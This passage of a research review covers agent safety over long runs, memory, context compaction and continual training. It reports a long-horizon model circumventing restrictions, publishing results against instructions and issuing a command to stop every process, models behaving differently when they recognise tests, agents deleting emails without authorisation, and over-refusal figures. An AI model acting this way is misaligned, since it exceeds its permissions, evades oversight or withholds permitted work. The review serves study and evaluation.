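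OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Longer runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model limited, monitored use inside the company, where it misbehaved in ways that the release tests had not captured. It often kept looking for a way around restrictions, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In one case it published a result outside the company despite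 instructions to share it only internally. In other work, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something that nobody would have approved.

A test that accurately measures how often an agent takes unwanted actions in short tasks can still be misleading about long ones, simply because long tasks have more steps. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, independently of the others. A 20-step task then has a 2% chance of at least one such action, and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. But OpenAI's model also differed from its predecessors in how it responded to obstacles, and OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs. The company did not report how much each of these factors contributed.

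OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

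This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no counts, and a replay does not always produce the same behaviour twice. The severity ratings also seem to partly reflect luck. One "low-severity" miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Release tests need that kind of link, although tests built from past incidents are bound to favour failures that someone has already seen.

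### Tests that models recognise

Models can often tell standard tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs like exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of simulated ones.

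There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it does not always do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they induced it. On that evidence, models will tend to look safer than they are in tests they recognise.

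The error can also go in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes that nothing around it is real. In simulated security exercises, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this suspicion explained the attacks.

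Models are less likely to recognise a test when it replays real work, but this advantage may be shrinking. Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated its use on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

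That check can remove only the suspicions that a model states. Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so the true rate of suspicion may be higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

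## Does an agent become less safe as it builds up memory and skills?

In most experiments so far, agents do worse on safety tests after building up memory and skills, even when all of their work was harmless. Researchers test an agent with fixed weights, let it build up conversation, notes or skills from ordinary work, and then repeat the tests. The size of the change varies widely between models and tests, and nobody has measured how often it harms the users of commercial assistants.

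### Drift within a long session

Some change happens before an agent has saved anything. Coding agents such as Claude Code may work for hours in one session. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model keeps its trained persona, the manner of a helpful programming assistant, during such work. A model asked about its favourite programming language in a new chat may explain that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may simply answer "Python".

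Volunteers donated 57 long sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, a similar product from OpenAI. A question in the middle of a session would change what followed, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, put an unrelated question to the copy and then discarded it. They compared each answer with the same model's answer after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (persona lost) to 3 (persona intact). The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real context than after the filler.

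Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly after that. Excerpts from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. The models therefore seem to respond to being surrounded by coding work rather than to anything they slowly picked up from a particular user. The size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by an average of 0.165 points with the main judge, but judges from five model families disagreed even on whether the average score rose or fell.

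Saying that it likes Python does not make a model harmful, so this is evidence about tone rather than safety. Some models also became worse at following simple instructions. When the researchers asked for one command and nothing else, the long context made four Anthropic models add forbidden text more often and several other companies' models write much longer replies. Newer models often kept to strict formats.

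The early onset is consistent with an older result. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the common assumption that a model strays further from its instructions with every turn. They measured $D_t$, the divergence at turn $t$ between a model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the user's goal. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

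$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, the divergence tends to move toward $-a/b$ and settle around it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this level was estimated at 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6.

This result is encouraging but narrow. The study covered three open models that are now old, in conversations of about ten turns, and divergence from GPT-4.1 does not measure harm. Noise alone also tends to make $b$ negative, because a turn with unusually high divergence will usually precede a lower one even if the underlying level is slowly rising. A model could also settle at an unacceptable level. But if drift does settle quickly, evaluators can easily address part of the problem by testing a model partway through real work as well as in an empty context.

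### Rules that disappear from a summary

Long sessions also bring a more abrupt change, which developers call compaction. When a session nears the limit of the context window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Compaction made almost no difference to the persona drift that Ding and colleagues measured. But the summary is meant to keep the task going, so it records the goal and the progress and may omit the user's instructions about how to do the work.

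Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an assistant much like Ana's. The user asked the agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task to deleting spam.

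In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted users' constraints into contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept only 17% of the constraints on average. They kept far more when the contexts were shorter, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in records from Hermes Agent.

A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, Chen asked the models to do something the rule forbade. A program rather than a judge model checked each action. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, they broke rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Three judge models read 81 of the compacted contexts to check whether the rule had survived. The agents never broke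 the rule when it had survived, but broke it 40% of the time when it had not. The models broke rules because they no longer had them in context, not because they had become more willing to defy instructions.

The model that writes the summary affects rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An evaluator who tests a model without the product's summariser would miss this difference.

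Standard red-teaming would probably miss it too, because most safety benchmarks consist of requests that are harmful under anyone's rules. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by about 50 percentage points for rules that only one organisation might have, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as protecting a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and do not need a reminder in the context. Ana's wish to see drafts before they go out is a specific rule, like the spending limit.

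*The Missing Boundary (2026)* separates the effect of losing rules from the effect of losing context in general. Violations stayed at 0% when the compacted context kept the limits on what the agent could do, but rose to 87% when it omitted those limits. The experiment used four "high-yield" domains, so 87% is probably near the top of the range.

An agent that has lost its rules can still do good work, which makes the loss hard to notice. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on tasks long enough to need several compactions. For the two models with large context windows that compacted regularly, scores hardly depended on how early compaction began. But in one benchmark, in which the agent has to rebuild an existing program without copying it or using the internet, the summary from the first compaction left out about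 one of the three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agent's progress survived because it was in files the agent could reread, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

The remedy is fairly simple if the harness can identify which sentences are rules. Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and the violation rate in the main test returned to 0%. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract users' constraints and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen also found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness left intact. Ana's profile is part of the system prompt, so it would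 also survive compaction, including any mistaken permission in it.

### Lessons from harmless work

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stored experience. Its agents wrote and stored a short lesson after each task, while their weights stayed fixed. For each new task, the harness retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to the context.

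The researchers used two existing systems for storing lessons. Agent Workflow Memory builds its store in advance and doesn't change it afterwards. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as it works, from failures as well as successes. Seven models gained experience from harmless tasks only. They used working copies of shops, forums and similar websites, and did 269 household tasks in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks: 100 browser tasks in BrowserART, 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 household instructions in SafeAgentBench. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after the agents received lessons from Agent Workflow Memory.

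| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
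| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose, by averages of about 12, 3 and 8 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Some individual rises are weak evidence, such as Claude's on BrowserART, which was six tasks out of 100 and could easily be chance. But chance is a poor explanation for all 21 rises, although the comparisons are not independent because every model faced the same requests.

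With ReasoningBank, Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety tests after every 10 web tasks and every 20 household tasks. Attack success rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but it is slow, since three percentage points is about 20 of the 657 cases.

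#### Length or content?

Models often perform worse when their context is longer, whatever it contains. To rule this out, the researchers removed the lessons and padded the system prompt with extra wording of the same average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without lessons, 51% with lessons from ReasoningBank and 38% with padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. Padding had little effect on the other models either, so most of the rise must come from the lessons' content. The control does not show whether other kinds of lessons, such as when to ask for help, would have had the same effect.

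#### A bias towards acting

Three annotators then examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one case, the agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It had retrieved a lesson about the importance of activating key components such as lighting, and it planned to light the candle and put it away. The lesson itself was harmless and came from tasks in which switching things on was the right thing to do. In other cases, the lesson was a general routine for finding, opening and moving things, which the agent followed when it should have declined the task.

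Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a store is biased towards acting. The agent was right to carry out every task in it, so its lessons cover how to finish a task and almost nothing about when to refuse one. Attacks succeeded even more often when the agent retrieved more lessons at a time, although each lesson was harmless by itself.

Part of the rise in the household test came from better-formatted plans. In 39% of Claude's changed responses and 27% of GPT-4o's, the lesson mainly corrected the format of a plan that had previously failed because of its structure. These agents had seemed safer partly because they made such errors. An attack success rate depends on both an agent's willingness to carry out a harmful request and its skill at doing so, and experience can increase both.

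#### Storing refusals

Real users make some harmful requests, so a deployed agent would also store experience of those. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the stream and controlled what the agent remembered of them. Attack success kept rising when the agent remembered only carrying them out. The rise was much smaller when it remembered refusing, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. This is over-refusal, in which an agent declines legitimate requests because they resemble ones it should decline. Household agents with a mixture of both kinds of memory fell in between.

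A developer could keep an agent's attack success rate steady by filling its memory with refusals, but this would make the agent less useful. Anyone who repeats a safety test on a learning agent should also repeat a test of ordinary tasks, because the safety test alone would not detect this decline.

### A local habit becomes a general rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. They found that agents became less safe after accumulating memory, and that agents built and reused tools with security flaws. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, were affected too. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, object that comparing total failures before and after an agent changes itself cannot show which failures the changes caused, since agents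 sometimes fail by chance.

Their own benchmark, which appeared in September 2026, pairs every evolving agent with a copy that does not evolve. Both work for a fictional user, Alice Chen, whose email, calendar, health and bank records fill 89 files. Each of the 48 test sequences has ten tasks. In the first five, the evolving agent can rewrite one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. A judge tells it whether it has done each job, but never whether it has done so safely. The agent then stops learning, and both agents take the last five tasks, which test safety.

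In one sequence, an agent running on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a rule to share health, financial and insurance details whenever a task involved coordinating with family. When Alice later wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, the agent's note to the friend included the time of her gynaecological check-up and her doctor's name. Another agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller requested it, when it should have hidden them by default.

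#### What a search for failures can show

Das and colleagues selected the safety tests for their main comparison by having a program rewrite each one up to five times, looking for a version that the evolving agent would fail and its copy would pass. In the selected tests, the evolving agents failed 316 times out of 720 (44%) and their copies never failed. Because the tests were selected this way, these figures shouldn't be read as general failure rates. The evolving agents also completed more of the tasks, 47% against 36%.

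Suppose two identical agents each fail 30% of the time, at random. On any one version of a test, the chance that the first fails while the second passes is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$. If each version is independent and the search can try six, it will find such a version for

$$1 - (1-0.21)^6 \approx 76\%$$

of the tests. A list of those successes would show one agent failing every time and the other never failing, although there is no difference between them.

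The results for all the versions the search tried are more informative. In 3,435 attempts each, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their copies failed 833 times (24%). Only the evolving agent failed in 514 attempts, and only its copy failed in 242. These two counts would be about equal if the agents were identical, so the difference is good evidence that evolution added failures on these tasks.

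Even the gap of eight percentage points does not apply to ordinary use, because the search started from tests that the copy had already passed once and revised them to make the evolving agent fail. Some of the resulting requests are leading. The one about dinner asked for "the complete context from my appointment details", which might have led a human assistant to overshare too. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they found may not be representative. Like red-teaming, the search shows that a failure is possible and how it happens.

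#### Reading the agent's reasoning

The changes were partly visible in the agent's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. With Kimi K2.5, unsupported claims remained at the end of the reasoning in 70% of the evolved agent's traces and 43% of its copy's. Das and colleagues used such signs to build a monitor, which stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

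The monitor caught about 90% of failures that came from altered instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools and skills. When a faulty tool discloses the data, the reasoning that led to its use can look innocent. False alarms would also be a burden in practice. If 1% of outputs were harmful, the monitor would raise about 71 correct alarms and 960 false ones per 10,000 outputs.

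#### Personal tastes in professional settings

Memory can also change what an agent does without changing its willingness to refuse. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one scenario, the agent's memory records that the user likes to skim novels. When the agent later has to merge a large product catalogue, it picks the "quick" data check over the "comprehensive" one. The request, tool and model are the same as they would be without the memory.

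The researchers wrote 105 scenarios like this, in which a personal trait such as impatience or thrift had no bearing on a professional task. For each scenario, they measured the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did with no memory. Across eight models, this share was between 38% and 83% with the biased memories, and between 5% and 12% with neutral memories of similar length and detail. The presence of memories therefore explains little of the change.

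Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to increase the drift, so these results are worst cases. Some of the memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that had no words in common with the tool, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They state that they measured susceptibility to such drift, not how often it occurs.

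Some public tools have the vulnerable kind of setting. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 tools. The researchers tried to induce drift in samples of flagged and unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, a memory of the user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a code project public even though the project was subject to US health-privacy rules.

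The effect persisted when the researchers used three common memory systems instead of a fixed list. These systems often stored a preference without its personal context, turning a habit at home into a general instruction, much as Ana's assistant did with her remark about lunch. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that such errors can accumulate as an agent summarises and reuses its own notes. They propose checking each entry for consistency before storing it, but they have not tested the idea.

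Simple defences helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, but the share was 7% with neutral memories. A filter that removed irrelevant memories worked perfectly on the original scenarios, where home and work never overlapped. On harder cases, it discarded 39% of the memories the agent needed.

### From experiments to everyday use

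In all of these studies, a model cannot reliably tell how widely a sentence in its context should apply. It follows a lesson about lighting where lighting is dangerous, and it stops following a rule once a summary leaves that rule out. This shared mechanism explains why harmless material can cause harm, and it makes the general result more credible than any single figure.

These experiments cover short periods. Sequences in SEABench have ten tasks, and Zhao and colleagues' longest run had a little over 800 steps. A person who gave an assistant 20 tasks a day would reach 800 tasks in 40 days. Over a year, the agent's memory would fill with contradictory and outdated entries, and the harness would have to discard some. The agent might become worse than any of these experiments suggest, or its user's corrections might make it better.

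Automated judges graded many of the results. GPT-4o scored Zhao and colleagues' safety tests, though they report that its verdicts agreed closely with human annotators'. In SEABench, Kimi K2.5 judged all the agents, including itself. Compared with 70 human judgements, it falsely reported two safety failures and missed none. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because Chen and Dabas and colleagues graded actions by fixed rules and also found large effects.

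A more serious limitation is that the agents were mostly research systems. The researchers chose what the agents stored, how the harness retrieved it and, in several studies, which requests came next. Commercial assistants have their own filters and instructions, which their developers can change at any time. Two studies did use records of real work, but Ding and colleagues measured tone, and Salle and colleagues measured which instructions survived. It is also unclear whether newer models are less affected. In a September 2026 extension of the persona tests, GPT-6 showed almost no drift, while Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.2 points on the three-point scale.

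To learn how often experience makes an agent less safe in ordinary use, researchers could keep the paired design but drop the search. They would draw requests at random from real use and give each one to an experienced agent and to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy acts harmfully on 0.1% of requests and the experienced agent on 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 requests per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, according to a standard calculation for independent samples. They would also need memory stores from many users.

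## What happens to safety when learning changes the model's weights?

The agents in those experiments had fixed weights, so deleting a bad note could undo at least part of the damage. A weight update is harder to undo, and it can weaken behaviour unrelated to the new lesson. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s.

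### How one lesson overwrites another

Training changes the model's weights in small steps. In each step, a program shows the model some examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the current examples, so if they are all about coding, the calculation doesn't include the step's effect on refusals.

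Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, give a simple test of whether a step will do harm. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient for the new task, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient for an old one, and $\eta$ the size of the step. The step changes the loss on the old task by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}},$$

so the old task suffers whenever the product of the two gradients is negative.

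A toy model has two weights, and its loss gradient is $(3, -1)$ for coding and $(-2, -1)$ for refusals. Their dot product is $-6 + 1 = -5$. A training step of size 0.01 on coding lowers the coding loss by 0.10 but raises the refusal loss by 0.05, because the two tasks push the first weight in opposite directions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method removes the conflicting part of the step, leaving $(1, -2)$. The refusal loss stays about the same, but the coding loss falls by only 0.05. In this example, protecting the old behaviour halves the speed of learning, and it requires some refusal examples to compute the second gradient.

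A developer could simply lock the weights responsible for safety if they were separate from the rest, but evidence from five small open models suggests that safety is not easily separated. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most, then trained the models further on maths problems or on harmful answers. Updates along those directions were unusually effective at teaching both. Removing those directions from an update that mixed maths with harmful material made the model less harmful but also worse at maths. The experiments rule out only a simple geometric separation between safety and other learning, but many proposed defences depend on one.

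### Ways to protect old behaviour

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, sorts the remedies into three families: replay, regularisation and changes of architecture.

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. To preserve safety, these examples would be harmful requests paired with refusals. A variant called distillation stores the old model's numerical scores for each possible next token and trains the new model to reproduce them.

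Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before. In the version that Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapted to safety, training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is its value after safety training, and $F_i$ estimates how much the safety task depends on it. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which must be high enough that the model doesn't forget its safety training but low enough that it can still learn.

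The architectural approach puts new learning in separate parts, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original ones stay frozen. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which undoes any damage to safety. But while the adapter is in use, it can alter refusals as much as any other change to the weights.

Researchers developed most of these methods to preserve skills. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that work on replay and regularisation has focused on retaining tasks rather than alignment.

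### Measuring what a model has forgotten

The standard measures are calculated from a table of scores. Evaluators train a model in $T$ stages, one task per stage, and test it on every task after each stage. $R(i,j)$ is the model's score on task $j$ after stage $i$, and row 0 gives its scores before any of this training. In this made-up example, the model learns to refuse harmful requests, then to code, then to summarise documents. Scores are percentages.

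| Tested | Refusals | Coding | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 38 | 54 |
| After refusal training | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| After coding | 88 | 70 | 60 |
| After summaries | 80 | 68 | 75 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, here 74.3%. *Backward transfer* measures how later training affected earlier tasks:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,j) - R(j,j)\big) = \frac{(80-95)+(68-70)}{2} = -8.5.$$

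*Forward transfer* measures how much earlier training helped with tasks the model had not yet practised:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(R(j-1,j) - R(0,j)\big) = \frac{(40-38)+(60-54)}{2} = 4.$$

Backward transfer averages the changes across tasks, so it can make a large loss of safety look like moderate forgetting on every task. Here it was −8.5 points, but coding barely changed while refusals fell by 15 points. Even the 15-point drop understates the problem, because the share of harmful requests that the model carries out rose fourfold, from 5% to 20%. If coding had improved by 15 points, backward transfer would have been zero despite the same drop in refusals. A safety evaluator therefore needs the individual columns, including one for harmless requests.

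Papers also use the terms differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forward transfer from an untrained network, whereas Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use the term for how much training on a task improves performance on that same task.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model can score low on a task and still retain the relevant knowledge. They trained language models on sequences of text-classification tasks, then froze everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Retraining that layer alone closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together when the original training had used replay or distillation, and about three quarters of it after plain sequential training. This suggests that lost performance may be largely repairable, although the tasks did not include refusals.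 Until the model is repaired, users still get the deployed model's answers.

### Collapses between tests

The table has one row per stage, so it cannot show what happens during a stage. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested image classifiers after every update. The classifiers' performance on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern the paper named the stability gap.

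In one experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of object in 20 stages, with replay. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task since learning it averaged 0.5%, so it had completely lost almost every old skill at some point. Testing only every 1,000 updates gave 3.6% instead of 0.5%, because it missed the deepest drops. These drops also occurred with weight penalties and distillation, and they were larger when successive tasks were less alike.

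*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that other researchers have found the gap even with full replay, where the network keeps training on all its old data, and even when the new task resembles the old ones. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports a similar fall and recovery in language models given further training on medical text, although their scores did not fall to nearly zero.

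None of these studies measured refusals, so it is unknown whether safety behaviour dips in the same way. The risk depends on which weights reach users. Cursor deploys only finished checkpoints, so users never interact with weights from partway through an update. If a system learned after every conversation, users would interact with those intermediate weights too. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controlled part of the data could cause a dip deliberately.

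### Harmless training and weaker refusals

The best-known evidence on safety concerns a single round of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo once through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Larger training steps generally weakened safety more, but repeating the data did not necessarily weaken it further.

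Mixing safety examples into the training data only partly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful responses. The share of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more examples of the same kind evidently did not lower it further.

Both models are now obsolete, but the effect also appears in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful answers did.

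#### Three tasks in a row

A deployed model that keeps learning would go through many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) come closest to testing this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to write code, summarise German news and answer science questions, one harmless task after another. They tried all six orders and measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests. On average, it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. No order brought either model back to its starting rate.

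The order of the datasets strongly affected Llama's final attack success rate, which ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Its rate after training on science questions was only 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. An evaluator who had tested each dataset separately would have badly misjudged the effect of the sequence. Safety also didn't always decline steadily. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% after two tasks to 57.9% after the third. The damage didn't require varied tasks, since training on three successive batches of coding examples also raised attack success, by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

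A developer who watched only the scores on the three tasks would have thought the training sequence had succeeded, because scores on tasks learned earlier fell by at most about 2 points on average. Llama also refused fewer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, going from 72.4% before training to about 12% afterwards. Many users would call that an improvement, so user satisfaction could rise even as the model became less safe.

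#### What replay costs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 stored safety examples to the 5,000 task examples in each stage. They trained the model to give the stored answers, used distillation to keep its output close to the original model's, or did both. The table gives percentages averaged over three of the orders. "Harmful" is the attack success rate, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

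| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation mostly preserves the original model, including its faults, so Mistral, which was unsafe to begin with, stayed unsafe. Training on stored answers made both models much safer, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. In two orders that combined both methods, raising the share of harmless stored examples from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

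Alssum and colleagues had already found that distillation worked best of several continual-learning methods across three model families, even when some of the training data was harmful, though their models learned only one later task. The two studies suggest that replay can prevent much of the loss, provided the original behaviour is worth keeping.

Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, but whether an update preserved that direction was a poor guide to safety, so checking it could not replace behavioural tests. The version of Mistral with 1% attack success had moved far from its original direction, while the version with 46.7% had hardly moved.

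### Narrow training, broad effects

Weaker refusals are a fairly simple failure, in which the model does what someone asks when it shouldn't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger failure, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models began to behave badly on questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, which suggests that the apparent intent of the examples mattered.

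In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used over a million responses to test how common this is. They asked models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described an armed attack after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, so tests on small models may give false reassurance about larger ones.

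Broader misalignment also appeared late, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. For GPT-4o, much smaller training steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment. These remedies are easy to apply when a developer fine-tunes a model once, but harder when the model never stops training, because there is no final checkpoint to move earlier.

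Later work casts doubt on how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Much of the near-immediate recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce came from differences in response length. With length controlled, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides a benchmark covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and reports refusals, coherence and capability separately. With a single misalignment score, a model that has merely become incoherent can be mistaken for one that has become malicious.

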